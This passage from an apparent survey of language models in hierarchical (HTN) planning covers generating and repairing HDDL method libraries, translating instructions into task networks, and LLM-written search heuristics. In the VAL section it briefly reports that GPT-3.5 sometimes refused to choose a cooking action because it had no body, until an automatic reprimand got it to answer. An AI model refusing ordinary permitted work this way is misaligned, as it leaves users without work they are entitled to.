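  subtasks:    clearBlock(y), unstack(y, x), putDown(y)
```

The models often confused the fact "clear" with the task of clearing a block. In a method like this one, that confusion removes the recursive step, so the planner would handle a block with one other block on it but fail on a taller stack. A learned method for exactly two survivors has the same limit. Nobody has tested separately how well models write recursive methods, so the only evidence is errors like this one and the poor results in the deepest domain.

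The evidence is mixed on whether language models use task arguments consistently. HDDL requires every task to have the same number and types of parameters wherever it appears, and a single mismatch makes the whole file unusable. A related inconsistency occurred in L2HP, where "block" was used as both an object and a type. But missing and superfluous parameters were rare in Sinha's counts, and the 2026 models produced files that passed two parsers. Argument errors are also the easiest to find automatically.

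Wrong preconditions are more troublesome, because a method that has them can still be valid HDDL. One response is to leave preconditions out. In *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows*, Hsiao, Roberts and Smith (2026) used task networks to guide a language-model agent through long jobs. Their methods are short plain-English descriptions without preconditions, and a second call to a language model, rather than a planner, judges whether each step is finished. They compared networks written by people with networks that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote from a description of the problem, the agent's prompt and two sample entries.

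In Blocksworld, human-written and Gemini-written networks both helped a great deal. With nine blocks, the open model GPT-oss-120b solved 70% of the problems with a human-written network and under 5% without any. How Gemini's networks compared with the human-written ones varied, and Hsiao and colleagues found that Gemini's were generally less specific. Without a network, GPT-oss-120b often kept rereading the same two files until it ran out of steps, and never took notes. A person who has watched an agent do this will add "write down the details of the request" as a subtask, but a model that writes the network beforehand has only the problem description, which doesn't show that the subtask is needed.

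## How are faulty hierarchical models found and repaired?

One missing step in a method can make a nearly correct generated library useless. Lutalo and Bercher repair such methods using a language model and one plan that the repaired hierarchical model should accept. OpenAI's o4-mini repaired 145 of 156 damaged models this way, while an older symbolic technique repaired 57 or 76, depending on its settings. A successful repair makes the model accept the plan, but it may add the new step to the wrong method. A simpler approach, returning error messages to the language model, works for syntax errors but misses any fault that still lets the planner find a plan.

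### Methods as grammar rules

A context-free grammar is a set of rules for rewriting symbols. The rule "sentence → subject verb object", for example, replaces one symbol with three, and the rewriting continues until only words are left. Höller and colleagues showed in 2014 that total-order HTN models have the same structure:

| HTN model | Grammar | Package example |
|---|---|---|
| Initial task | Start symbol | transportPackage |
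| Compound task | Nonterminal (a symbol that rules replace) | truckTransport |
| Method | Rule | truckTransport → loadTruck drive unloadTruck |
| Action | Terminal (a symbol that stays) | drive |

The match depends on subtasks having a fixed order. A rule replaces a symbol with a sequence in the same position, so it can't interleave the steps of two deliveries as a partially ordered model can.

The grammar also leaves out preconditions and effects. Let L be the set of action sequences that the methods can produce, and E the set of sequences that can run from the initial state and reach any stated goal. The solutions of the HTN problem are L ∩ E, but the grammar describes only L, so it would accept a plan that loads the package into a truck parked in another city.

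Lutalo and Bercher can ignore E because their repairs only insert actions into methods, which changes L but not E. If the test plan can run, the repair only has to bring it into L. If it can't run, no insertion will make it a solution, and checking it against the grammar won't reveal the problem, so the user has to supply a plan that can run.

### Two repairs for one fault

Suppose that truckTransportM lacks its unloading step, and that transportPackage has a method for deliveries within one city, consisting of a single truck leg. Without the arguments, the relevant rules and the known good plan are:

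```
transportPackage -> truckTransport
truckTransport   -> loadTruck drive

good plan:          loadTruck drive unloadTruck
```

The rules produce only "loadTruck drive", so the model rejects the good plan. One insertion is enough to fix this, but it can go in either of two places:

| Repaired rule | Accepts the good plan? | Other tasks that use truckTransport |
|---|---|---|
| truckTransport → loadTruck drive **unloadTruck** | Yes | The package leaves the truck |
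| transportPackage → truckTransport **unloadTruck** | Yes | The package stays in the truck |

A person would put the step inside truckTransport, because taking a package somewhere by truck should include unloading it. The language model has no access to that reason. Lutalo and Bercher replace all the names before they write the prompt, so o4-mini would receive something like this:

```
rule_1: A1 -> A2
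rule_2: A2 -> 1 2
Target sequence: 1 2 3
```

The prompt also contains an instruction to make as few insertions as possible. Both repairs need one insertion, so nothing in the prompt favours the sensible repair. The researchers hid the names to stop the model from reciting published domains it might have seen in training. In this experiment, the model uses its ability to search through symbols and not its common sense about packages.

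Longer plans don't remove the ambiguity. The experiment uses grounded models, in which each method appears once for every combination of real objects, so the truck leg to the airport and the one to the final address have separate methods. On a journey between two cities, with both methods faulty, the first unloading step could go at the end of the truck leg, between the truck leg and the flight, or at the start of the method for the flight. The unloading step at the destination could go in two places. That gives 3 × 2 = 6 repairs with two insertions each, and only one of them makes both truck legs unload their own package. If the methods kept their variables, the sensible repair would be chosen, because a single insertion would cover both legs.

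### Searching for a repair and checking it

Lin and Bercher proved in 2021 that finding the smallest set of insertions is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The problem suits a language model because a program can quickly check each repair the model proposes and reject the wrong ones.

The older technique comes from Lin, Höller and Bercher (2024), in *Modeling Assistance for Hierarchical Planning*. They convert the repair into a new HTN problem and give it to a planner. At every gap in every method, extra tasks let the planner insert an action from the test plan or leave the gap empty. An insertion applies wherever the model uses the method, but it counts only once towards the cost, so the cheapest solution corresponds to the smallest repair. They also limit the number of insertions to

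U = |π| − γ,

where |π| is the length of the test plan and γ is the length of the shortest action sequence that the faulty model can produce. For the delivery within one city, U = 3 − 2 = 1. The drawback is that total-order HTN planning is in general harder than the repair problem, so the conversion can make the work harder than it needs to be.

Lutalo and Bercher's own procedure has three steps:

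1. **Prune the grammar.** A program removes rules that can't contribute to the test plan. Repairs never delete actions, so a rule that includes a flight is useless for a plan without one. So is a rule whose shortest result is longer than the plan.
2. **Ask for insertions.** The language model receives the remaining rules and the plan, with all names replaced. It may add actions to existing rules, but it may not delete or reorder anything or write new rules.
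3. **Check the result.** A standard parsing algorithm, Cocke-Younger-Kasami, tests whether the repaired grammar can produce the plan. It finds which symbols can generate each single action, then each pair of neighbouring actions, and so on up to the whole plan.

Pruning keeps the prompt short, but it can remove useful evidence. For the delivery within one city, it would remove the method for journeys between cities because that method includes a flight. Even a model that could read the names would then lack the evidence that other deliveries need truckTransport to unload the package.

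### How many models it repaired

Lin and colleagues created the damaged models by taking 200 problems with known solutions from 11 domains of the 2020 planning competition and giving each action in each method a 30% chance of removal. In 33 problems nothing was removed, and in 11 more the known plan still worked, which left 156 problems. The test plans have between 3 and 50 actions.

Lutalo and Bercher ran two versions of the symbolic technique, one that guarantees the smallest repair and a faster one that doesn't. Each had 20 minutes per problem. They also tested a second language model, the open-weight gpt-oss-120b.

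| Domain | Problems | o4-mini | gpt-oss-120b | Symbolic, faster | Symbolic, smallest repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiking | 20 | 17 | 15 | 11 | 0 |
| Transport | 18 | 17 | 16 | 10 | 0 |
| Entertainment | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Rover | 20 | 18 | 17 | 14 | 13 |
| Monroe, fully observable | 17 | 17 | 16 | 0 | 8 |
| Monroe, partially observable | 19 | 18 | 19 | 3 | 5 |
| Depots | 20 | 17 | 17 | 3 | 4 |
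| Woodworking | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Satellite | 13 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| Blocksworld | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Childsnack | 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 3 |
| **Total** | **156** | **145** | **140** | **76** | **57** |

Repairs succeeded 93% of the time with o4-mini, 90% with gpt-oss-120b, and 37% and 49% with the symbolic versions. Of o4-mini's 11 failures, nine still didn't produce the plan, and two made changes that the prompt forbade. Failures became more common for plans of more than about 40 actions, which is a concern because the longest plan had only 50.

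The symbolic technique was very fast when it succeeded, but when it failed it usually ran into the 20-minute limit. The language model never reached the limit, and its run time rose gradually with the length of the plan. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the symbolic programs ran on a single Apple computer and o4-mini ran on OpenAI's much larger machines.

The repairs were usually small. o4-mini found a smallest possible repair for 42 of the 57 problems with a known minimum, and its average repair size across the 57 was 6% above the minimum. The faster symbolic version averaged 44% above it.

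It's less clear how much of the gain comes from the language model, because Lutalo and Bercher pruned the grammar for it but not for the symbolic technique. They suggest combining pruning with the older encoding but did not test this. Lin and colleagues proposed a different improvement, converting the repair into a logical satisfiability problem (SAT), for which very efficient solvers exist. Using a SAT solver on a pruned model might close much of the gap and would also guarantee the smallest repair.

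The damage was also random, whereas a language model's mistakes follow patterns. In Sinha's satellite library, most of the method errors were in the preconditions, which grammar repair can't fix. The technique suits the Overcooked libraries better because many of them left out an action entirely, but nobody appears to have tried it on them.

### What the names add

In *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026) tested how language models repair classical planning models when they can read the names. They used 12 PDDL domains in which earlier researchers had randomly added or removed preconditions and effects. Each domain came with plans that should work and plans that should fail at a particular step. The language models had to propose corrections, either from the domain alone or with the test plans included.

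The F₁ score in the table measures how closely the proposed corrections match the ones that would undo the damage. It combines precision (the share of proposed corrections that are right) with recall (the share of right corrections that the model proposed). A score of 1 is a perfect match.

| Repaired by | Sees test plans? | F₁ | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic program | Yes | 0.49 | 100% |
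| GLM 5.2 | No | 0.87 | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes | 0.82 | 92% |

The symbolic program always passes the tests because it adds corrections until it does. But it looks for the smallest set of corrections and picks arbitrarily when several sets are equally small, so it often makes the wrong change. GLM 5.2 identified the intended meaning of the actions far more often, but its corrections weren't guaranteed to pass the tests. In the Thoughtful domain, both language models in the table passed only 6% of the tests. The domains are public, so the models may have reproduced some of the answers from their training data.

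This is the same trade-off as in choosing between the two places for unloadTruck. The tests determine which repairs are acceptable, and the names suggest which one the author meant. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher propose letting a language model rank the candidate repairs while a symbolic program enforces the tests. This design looks right for hierarchical models too, but they leave it to future work even for PDDL.

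### Sending error messages back

Most systems that write planning models use a simpler loop. They run the new file through existing tools and return any complaints to the language model. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, describe an unusually complete version for PDDL problem files, where the domain is already given:

1. A parser reads the file.
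2. A checker compares it with the domain, looking for undeclared objects and for facts with the wrong number or type of arguments.
3. A planner searches for a plan, and a program called VAL confirms that the plan follows the rules in the files.
4. A second call to a language model compares the file with the original description and lists any mismatches.
5. If a check fails, the first model receives its old file along with the complaints and writes a new one.

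The loop ends when all checks pass, the model returns the same file again, the checks produce no usable advice, or the attempts run out. Rosa and colleagues allowed one draft and two repairs in their main experiments. Only step 4 takes the user's request into account. They found that files that passed every check often still differed from the reference problem, even when the model was GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

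For HTN libraries, no published experiment seems to measure how much such a loop helps by itself. La and colleagues asked Claude to fix the syntax and preserve the intended structure, which may be why it corrected little beyond typos. Jacopin and Takahashi measured the combined gain from detailed instructions, division into passes and validation between passes. *LODGE* (2025) builds hierarchies of robot actions and tests their preconditions and effects in a simulator. A central component then handles errors that involve more than one level. LODGE had higher success rates than earlier systems, but those results are for the complete design.

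The evidence for PDDL is better. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) compares several kinds of feedback with no feedback and reports that feedback significantly improved the generated domains. One kind uses **landmarks**, facts that every valid plan must make true at some point, such as the package being in a plane on its way to another city. Landmarks could be as effective as more detailed feedback from plan validation. This is useful because someone who can't write PDDL can still name a few things that have to happen.

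Two other PDDL results are for whole systems and don't isolate the effect of feedback. In *NL2Plan* (Gestrin, Kuhlmann and Seipp, 2024), GPT-4 built a model from a short text, and a validator returned one error at a time. After eight messages the system accepted the action even if it was still faulty. The system solved 10 of 15 tasks, compared with 2 for GPT-4 planning directly. *PDDLCoder* (2026), in which an agent writes and revises the model with external tools, produced executable plans for 89.6% of its test problems.

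It may be possible to prevent syntax errors without a repair loop. *Addressing the Challenges of Planning Language Generation* (2025) describes constrained decoding, in which a PDDL grammar restricts what the language model can write next. HDDL also has a formal syntax, so the same technique should work for methods.

### Which faults need a test plan or a person

If the model omits the unloading step from a delivery within one city, the planner still finds a plan, so error messages won't reveal the fault unless the problem includes a goal or an annotation. Testing the model against a known good plan reveals the fault immediately, because the model rejects it.

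| Source of feedback | Faults it can reveal | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Parser and domain checker | Misspelt keywords, undeclared types, wrong numbers of arguments | Anything wrong in a well-formed method |
| Planner | Missing methods or impossible preconditions that leave a problem without a plan | Faults that still allow some plan |
| Plan that should work | Missing steps, wrong order, conditions that are too strict | Faults in methods the plan doesn't use; methods that allow too much |
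| Plan that should fail | Methods or actions that allow too much | Bad behaviour that nobody included in a test |
| Person | A repair in the wrong place; a model of the wrong task | Whatever the person overlooks |

Faults are easier to find than to repair. A good plan can reveal that subtasks are in the wrong order, but grammar repair can't swap them because it can only insert actions. Grammar repair also uses only one good plan. Lutalo and Bercher suggest adding more plans, including invalid ones, and extending the technique to missing methods and wrong arguments.

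Lin and colleagues propose that after each round, a user keep the corrections that make sense and forbid the others before the program searches again. For example, if the program put unloadTruck in transportPackage, the user could forbid that insertion, and the next search would have to put the step in truckTransport.

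## Can an everyday instruction be translated into a task network?

Even with a correct method library, a planner needs a request, and few people want to write one in HDDL. A language model can write it for them. Lawley and MacLellan (2023) found in *VAL* that users approved 97% of GPT-4's choices of task. But choosing the task is only one step of the translation, and the planner can't detect a well-formed translation that doesn't match what the user wanted.

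### From a sentence to an initial task network

Take the instruction "Send both parcels to the harbour, the fragile one first." The user has two parcels at the depot, glassware (pck1) and books (pck2). A lamp (pck3) that belongs to someone else is there too, and the state lists both pck1 and pck3 as fragile. The translation takes five steps:

1. **Choose the tasks.** "Send" corresponds to transportPackage, and "both" means that the network needs it twice.
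2. **Bind the names.** The task transportPackage(p, s, d) needs a package, a starting place and a destination. The sentence names only the harbour. The starting place comes from the state, and the parcels come from knowing who is speaking.
3. **Set the order.** The task for the glassware comes first.
4. **Add constraints.** This sentence needs none. "Send any two parcels" would need two variables and a constraint that they differ. Otherwise the planner could deliver one parcel and count it twice, if the library has a method for packages that have already arrived.
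5. **Detect what the library can't express.** If the user adds "and text me when they arrive" and no task sends messages, the translator should report this and not silently drop the request.

The result is an initial task network:

```
(:htn
  :parameters ()
  :subtasks (and
    (t1 (transportPackage pck1 depot harbour))
    (t2 (transportPackage pck2 depot harbour)))
  :ordering (and
    (t1 < t2)))
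```

The labels t1 and t2 let the last line refer to each task, which matters when the same task occurs more than once.

HDDL offers little help in translating "the fragile one". In the definition by Höller and colleagues, a constraint can require two parameters to be equal or different, or restrict a parameter to a constant or a type, but it can't refer to a fact such as fragile(pck1). Unless the library defines fragile packages as a separate type, the translator has to work out which package the user means before planning starts.

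Translating "first" as an ordering between tasks can also be stricter than the user intended. When the planner decomposes t1, every subtask inherits t1's place in the order, so the whole first delivery must end before any of the second begins. Even with two trucks at the depot, the planner can't load the books until the glassware is at the harbour. If the user only wanted the glassware to arrive first, this delay is unnecessary. *HDDL 2.1* (2023) proposes adding conditions on the states that a plan passes through, as PDDL 3.0 does. The network could then leave the two tasks unordered and require only that the glassware reach the harbour before the books.

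### Two wrong translations that the planner accepts

| Mistake | Change to the network | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|
| Lost order | The `:ordering` lines are missing | Delivers both parcels, in either order |
| Wrong parcel | t1 has pck3 in place of pck1 | Delivers a stranger's lamp and then the books; the glassware stays at the depot |

Both networks are valid HDDL, and both lead to plans that work. The missing ordering constraint may go unnoticed for a while, because the planner might deliver the glassware first anyway. Annotated tasks don't help detect the wrong parcel, because the verifier tests for at(pck3, harbour), which is true. Checking that the first parcel is fragile wouldn't help either, because the lamp is fragile.

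Binding names in a separate step can make such mistakes easier to see. In *Optimal Scene Graph Planning with Large Language Model Guidance* (2023), the first call to the language model only replaces descriptions with the unique identifiers of objects. In this example, the result would be "Send pck1 and pck2 to the harbour, pck1 first". Later calls translate that sentence into logic and correct the translation if it fails a set of checks. If it keeps failing, a person rephrases the request. The mistake with the lamp would still pass the checks, but anyone who compared the intermediate sentence with the list of parcels could spot it.

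### VAL: asking about unknown tasks

VAL, the Verbal Apprentice Learner, learns tasks from a conversation. A symbolic program runs the procedure and calls a GPT model for narrow language jobs:

1. Split the instruction into steps, put them in order and replace pronouns with the things they refer to.
2. For each step, choose a known action, or none.
3. Fill in the action's arguments from a list of known objects.
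4. Turn the result back into an English sentence and check whether it means the same as the user's words.
5. If nothing fits, ask the user "How do I do that?" and treat the answer as a new instruction.

If VAL knew only how to load, drive and unload, it would ask the user how to "Send the glassware to the harbour". The user's answer would become a new task with those three steps. VAL would ask about any step it still didn't know, building the hierarchy from the user's explanations. A last call to GPT decides which names should become variables. Users approved 81% of those decisions. A typical error left an important name fixed, so a task learned from the glassware might work only for glassware.

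Lawley and MacLellan asked 12 people to teach VAL to make onion soup in a version of the Overcooked game. VAL started with two actions, moving to an object and pressing the space bar. Nine people taught it the whole task, two got as far as cooking the soup, and one made no progress. VAL crashed for two of the three who didn't finish. All 12 had a lot of programming experience, so the study doesn't show how well people without that experience could teach VAL.

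GPT-3.5 sometimes refused to choose a cooking action because, as a language model, it had no body. VAL then sent an automatic reprimand, which got it to answer. VAL sent 29 of these reprimands to GPT-3.5 and none to GPT-4.

During the study, users had to approve or correct most of GPT's decisions, and many found this tedious. Lawley and MacLellan calculated how the check in step 4 would have performed in the users' place. It would have accepted 79% of the correct task choices and only 1% of the wrong ones, so it could replace roughly four fifths of the confirmations for task choice.

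VAL's learned tasks have no conditions, though, so it repeats the steps it was taught and doesn't search for a plan. It also carries out each action as soon as it has learned it, while the user is still explaining. The designers chose this because users were confused when nothing happened. An undo button can reverse these actions in a game, but not in the real world, where a truck may already have left for the wrong harbour. Ten of the 12 participants used the game's undo button, with a median of six times.

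### STARS: screening answers before a person sees them

Kirk, Wray and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis*, reversed the division of labour. In their system, STARS, the user gives a broad instruction such as "tidy kitchen" along with its main subtasks, and the language model proposes the details. For each object, GPT-3 suggests several goals, such as "the mug is in the cupboard and the cupboard is closed". The robot's control program simulates using each suggestion to check whether it can parse the sentence, find every object mentioned and handle the ones that have to move. If a suggestion fails, the program sends back the reason, for example that it can't see a cabinet, and gets new suggestions. GPT-4 picks the most reasonable of the goals that pass, and the user answers yes or no. If the user rejects them all, they have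 to describe the goal themselves.

The output is a goal for a planner, not a task network, but the same screening would work for either. Screening was necessary because the robot couldn't have used over 70% of GPT-3's suggestions for the kitchen, 58% of those for putting away groceries and 85% of those for an office.

The table compares how STARS and an earlier version, which used prompt templates without screening, performed in a simulated building. Completion is the share of goals the robot achieved without a person checking. The last two columns show how many words a user needed to reach 100%.

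| Job | Objects | Completion, templates | Completion, STARS | Words, templates | Words, STARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy a kitchen | 35 | 52.5% | 77.5% | 403 | 127 |
| Store groceries | 15 | 66.7% | 94.4% | 92 | 44 |
| Organise an office | 12 | 35.7% | 92.9% | 184 | 60 |

The design almost guarantees the 100%, because the user rejects suggestions until one is right and otherwise supplies the goal. The user's effort is more informative. In the kitchen, 76 of the 127 words were the original instructions, and the other 51 were one-word answers. The template version required 327 extra words. But 51 questions are still a lot for one kitchen, even if the robot remembers the answers and doesn't have to ask again.

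The kitchen results also show that screening can't catch every wrong goal. Every goal the robot used there was reasonable for some user, but more than a fifth were wrong for this one. The robot couldn't tell that the mugs on the table were dirty and the ones in the rack were clean. When Kirk and colleagues told GPT-4 to make three assumptions of this kind, including that dishes on the table were dirty, completion rose to 92.5%. The lamp at the depot poses the same kind of problem, since it exists, is fragile and can go in a truck, and so would pass screening.

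### Writing the order as temporal logic

**Linear temporal logic** (LTL) states conditions over time. It treats order as part of the goal, where HDDL treats it as a relation between tasks. The formula ◇p means that p is true at some point, so the parcel instruction becomes

◇(d₁ ∧ ◇d₂),

where d₁ is the act of delivering the glassware and d₂ the act of delivering the books. At some point the glassware is delivered, and from then on the books still have to be.

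It matters that these symbols stand for acts. Suppose that they stood for the facts a₁, "the glassware is at the harbour", and a₂, "the books are at the harbour". If the books arrived at noon and the glassware at one, both facts would be true at one o'clock. The formula would hold even though the order was wrong. With facts, the instruction needs the operator U, "until":

(¬a₂ U a₁) ∧ ◇a₂.

The books must not be at the harbour until the glassware is there, and they must arrive eventually. A language model could easily write the first formula while using the second meaning of the symbols, and no syntax check would catch the mistake.

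Puerta-Merino and colleagues name a 2023 system by Luo, Xu and Liu as one of the first to use a language model this way. It turned an instruction into an HTN-like structure in ordinary language and then into LTL. All three later worked with others on a fuller version, which Xu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *NL2HLTL2PLAN*, describe step by step. GPT-4 first writes a tree of tasks and then, in separate calls, decides the order among tasks with the same parent:

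```
1    Send both parcels to the harbour
1.1    Send the glassware
1.2    Send the books
order: 1.1 before 1.2
```

GPT-4 rephrases the order of the tasks as a sentence that leaves out what they involve, such as "task 1.1 should be completed before task 1.2". Mistral-7B, a smaller model fine-tuned on such sentences, turns it into a formula. Finally, GPT-4 expands the lowest tasks into predefined commands, such as picking up and moving an object. Each formula stays short because it covers only one parent task and its children. This suits Mistral-7B, which was trained on short formulas. However, the method needs many model calls, seven for this small tree.

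The tree is simpler than a task network. It has no preconditions or effects, and it can't specify the order of two subtasks that belong to different parents. GPT-4 also generates the decomposition itself, because there is no library of methods to choose from.

In a simulated home, Xu and colleagues tested instructions that combined one to four household jobs, 50 of each size. The comparison system, SMART-LLM, has a language model write Python code for the robots. With one robot, the results were:

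| Jobs in the instruction | Correct translation | Correct result | Correct result, SMART-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 92% | 48% |
| 2 | 92% | 84% | 16% |
| 3 | 86% | 78% | 46% |
| 4 | 84% | 74% | 36% |

SMART-LLM improves from two jobs to three only because the researchers started splitting the instructions for it after its output no longer fit in GPT-4's context window.

A language model had written these instructions by combining shorter ones, so real speech might be harder. In a second test, four people rephrased instructions for a robot arm that sorts fruit and vegetables onto plates. The pipeline and GPT-4 planning directly both succeeded every time on the four tasks reported. For short requests with a simple order, the logic mainly shortened the arm's path.

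### Which step goes wrong

VAL and the LTL pipeline are the only systems here with separate figures for the steps of translation:

| Step | VAL, approved by users | LTL pipeline, free of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Split the instruction into tasks | 93%, including order and pronouns | 98.7% |
| Choose a known task | 82% with GPT-3.5, 97% with GPT-4 | No separate figure |
| Fill in the arguments | 88% | No separate figure |
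| Set the order | Counted in the first row | 98.2% |
| Write the formula | Not needed | 97.2% |
| Expand into robot commands | Not needed | 97.5% |

These rates apply to single decisions, and an instruction needs several. If errors are independent, VAL with GPT-4 would translate a two-task instruction correctly in about

0.93 × (0.97 × 0.88)² ≈ 68%

of cases without any confirmation. The same calculation for the LTL pipeline, with one parent and two lowest tasks, gives about 89%. The two numbers don't rank the systems, because VAL dealt with people typing freely and the pipeline mostly with machine-written text.

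VAL with GPT-4 was weakest at identifying a task's arguments. This is plausible, since a task list is short and fixed, while "the fragile one" can refer to anything in the building. The choice of article can also change what an instruction requires. Xu and colleagues found that "place the sliced tomato on the pan" could lead to commands that sliced the tomato again, though slicing would have been right if the instruction had said "a sliced tomato".

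A language model can invent an order as well as lose one. Given an instruction to put bread in the oven, place a pot in the pool and move a bowl at any time, GPT-4 required the bread to come before the pot. Xu and colleagues counted this as a mistake because the text doesn't specify an order, though many people would probably have read it the way GPT-4 did. An invented order is less harmful than a lost one if it only slows the robots down, but it can also make a request impossible to carry out.

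Newer measurements are scarce. The closest one for HDDL is Schwaab and Pereira's test of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model often got the order wrong, even though it was translating formal goals and so had no ambiguous names to resolve.

Later systems have mostly extended these designs. Wray, Kirk and Laird (2024), in *Eliciting Problem Specifications via Large Language Models*, use a model to turn the description of a whole class of problems into a semi-formal specification for an existing reasoning program. *Challenges in Grounding Language in the Real World* (2025) proposes translating free speech either into a formalism or into simpler language that the robot's own parser can process. The second option lets the user read the translation. *Hierarchical Sampling-based Planner with LTL Constraints and Text Prompting* (2025) applies the LTL approach to robot motion. Nobody appears to have published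 the accuracy of each step for a 2026 model. A current model would very likely make fewer mistakes with order and syntax, but someone would still have to tell it who owns the lamp.

### Choosing from a list or composing something new

The safest translator only chooses from a fixed list of tasks and known objects. A program can reject any name that isn't on the list, so the planner only receives tasks that the library's author has written methods for. The translator can still make a wrong choice, such as picking the wrong parcel to send.

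The same restriction limits the requests the translator can handle. *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding* (Cohen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a general trade-off. A formal target gives a request a precise meaning and allows safety guarantees, but it limits which meanings the system can represent. The problem is worse if the translator must always choose a task from the list, because it will turn "repack the glassware and send it" into an ordinary delivery. The list therefore needs a "none of these" option, like the one in VAL's second step.

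HDDL doesn't impose the narrow version by itself, because an initial task network may contain primitive tasks as well as compound ones. A language model that sees all the operators could write a network made only of actions, including the bicycle courier action, which no method uses. The planner would still check the preconditions, but the methods would no longer restrict anything. A designer who relies on the library to limit behaviour has to restrict the initial network too, for instance to transportPackage and a few other top-level tasks.

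Some systems allow composition but limit the parts that can be used. VAL accepts a new task if the user can explain it in terms of actions VAL already has. *STAR* (2025), an unrelated system despite its name, first looks for a stored task tree that partly fits the request and has a language model adjust it. If there is none, the model composes a new tree after seeing five examples of the format. The system saves plans that ran successfully, which reduces later queries. But delivering the lamp would also count as a successful run, so the system could save a plan based on a misunderstanding.

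### What to ask the user, and when

Most of these systems ask for help when they detect a problem. VAL asks when no known action fits. In *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models* (2023), the planner tries a different subtask when the language model is uncertain how to carry out the current one. If there is no other subtask, the user decides what to do or stops the robot. These questions take little of the user's time because they are rare, but they don't help when the translator makes a mistake with high confidence, such as picking the lamp.

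Restating the whole request also covers those cases: "Take the glassware from the depot to the harbour, and then the books. Is that right?" This requires one question per instruction, compared with one for every decision in VAL's study. A plain program can generate the sentence from the HDDL file with a fixed template and a readable name for each parcel. If the ordering were missing, the program would print "in either order", and if t1 contained pck3, it would print "the lamp". A language model asked to restate the network might hide such errors, especially if it had also read the original instruction. The user has to see the sentence before the first truck is loaded, so the system can't act during the explanation, as VAL does.

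## Can a language model speed up the planner's search without changing its model?

A language model can also help a planner without writing any part of its library. Meneguzzi and colleagues used model-written estimates of the remaining work to decide which partial plan their planner should continue. With a language model and search algorithm chosen in advance for each domain, the planner solved 143 of 180 competition problems, compared with 132 and 130 when it used two standard estimates. A bad estimate can waste time or keep the search going forever, but every plan the search returns is still valid.

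### Choosing the next partial plan

SHOP follows one partial plan at a time and backtracks when that plan fails. Many newer planners keep a queue of partial plans, each with its own state, remaining tasks and actions so far. The planner **expands** one of them by decomposing its first remaining task with each applicable method or, if that task is an action, by applying it. It then adds the results to the queue and chooses the next partial plan to expand.

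A **heuristic** is a function h that estimates how many actions a partial plan still needs. Let g be the number of actions it already has. Three common search algorithms use these numbers differently:

- Greedy best-first search expands the partial plan with the lowest h.
- A* expands the one with the lowest g + h.
- Weighted A*, as used here, expands the one with the lowest g + 5h.

In classical planning, h needs only the state and the goal. Höller, Bercher and colleagues (2020), in *HTN Planning as Heuristic Progression Search*, point out that an HTN plan has to satisfy both the state and the hierarchy, so a planner has to consider both. The delivery from the city with two airports shows why. Here is a toy heuristic for its three legs:

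```
h(state, tasks):
    total = 0
    for each task in tasks:
        if it is an action:                 total += 1
        if it is truckTransport(p, s, d):   total += 3
        if it is planeTransport(p, s, d):   total += 3
            if no plane is at s in state:   total += 100
    return total
```

Decomposing transportPackage gives one partial plan for each departure airport. The only plane is at ap1.

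| Departure airport | Package is at | Tasks left | h from the state alone | h from the tasks alone | h from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ap0 | src | Truck leg, flight, truck leg | 9 | 9 | 109 |
| ap1 | src | Truck leg, flight, truck leg | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The states are identical, so a heuristic that uses only the state can't distinguish the two task lists. Counting tasks doesn't help either, because both lists have three legs. Only a heuristic that compares the flight's departure airport with the plane's location finds the problem before the planner works out the first truck leg.

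With this heuristic, greedy search finds the nine-action plan after 13 expansions. If a bug added the 100 when a plane *is* present, the search would first use five expansions on the route through ap0, reach a dead end, and then find the same plan after 18 expansions in total.

### How a language model writes the heuristic

People can write such functions by hand, but they need one for every domain. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, automated the writing for planning without hierarchies. They asked a language model for 25 Python heuristics per domain, tested them on 99 training problems and kept the best. The heuristics from DeepSeek R1 solved 373 of 720 new and mostly larger problems, compared with 243 for a standard heuristic called FF in the same planner. Generating all the heuristics for the study cost about $7. *Successor-Generator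 Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) describes a related system in which the model writes a heuristic for each problem, so every new problem requires more model calls.

Meneguzzi and colleagues adapted the approach of one heuristic per domain to total-order HTN planning:

1. The language model receives the HDDL domain, its smallest and largest test problems, documentation for the planner Pytrich and a working heuristic for another domain.
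2. It names the main bottleneck in the domain and writes a Python class. One function prepares lookup tables before the search, and another computes h for each partial plan.
3. The researchers repeat the request to get a batch of candidates, usually between 4 and 40.
4. They run each candidate on the smallest problem for up to 60 seconds, discard those that fail and select the one that needs the fewest expansions.

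The language model's work ends before the planner starts on the remaining problems.

Nine models wrote 928 candidate heuristics. The planner could load only 563 of them, and it solved at least one problem with 482. Most of the rejected files had a constructor that didn't fit Pytrich's interface. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 produced no usable heuristic in five of the six domains they attempted, mostly because of this error, so their failures show little about how well they understand planning. Meneguzzi and colleagues didn't change the prompt because doing so after seeing the test results would have biased the comparison.

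### What the heuristics achieved

The researchers used seven domains and gave each run 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory on one processor core. They compared the generated heuristics with two others in Pytrich that work in any domain. TDG calculates the minimum cost of decomposing each compound task and adds up the costs of the remaining tasks. LMCo counts the landmarks that the plan has yet to reach, using a method from *Landmark Generation in HTN Planning Revisited* (Putrich, Meneguzzi and Pereira, 2025). The researchers also ran PANDA, whose best configuration converts each partial plan into a classical planning problem and applies FF to it.

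| Domain | Problems | PANDA with FF | TDG | LMCo | Generated, fixed in advance | Generated, virtual best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barman | 20 | 18 | 18 | 19 | 18 | 20 |
| Blocksworld | 30 | 29 | 20 | 30 | 28 | 29 |
| Depots | 30 | 27 | 23 | 27 | 26 | 30 |
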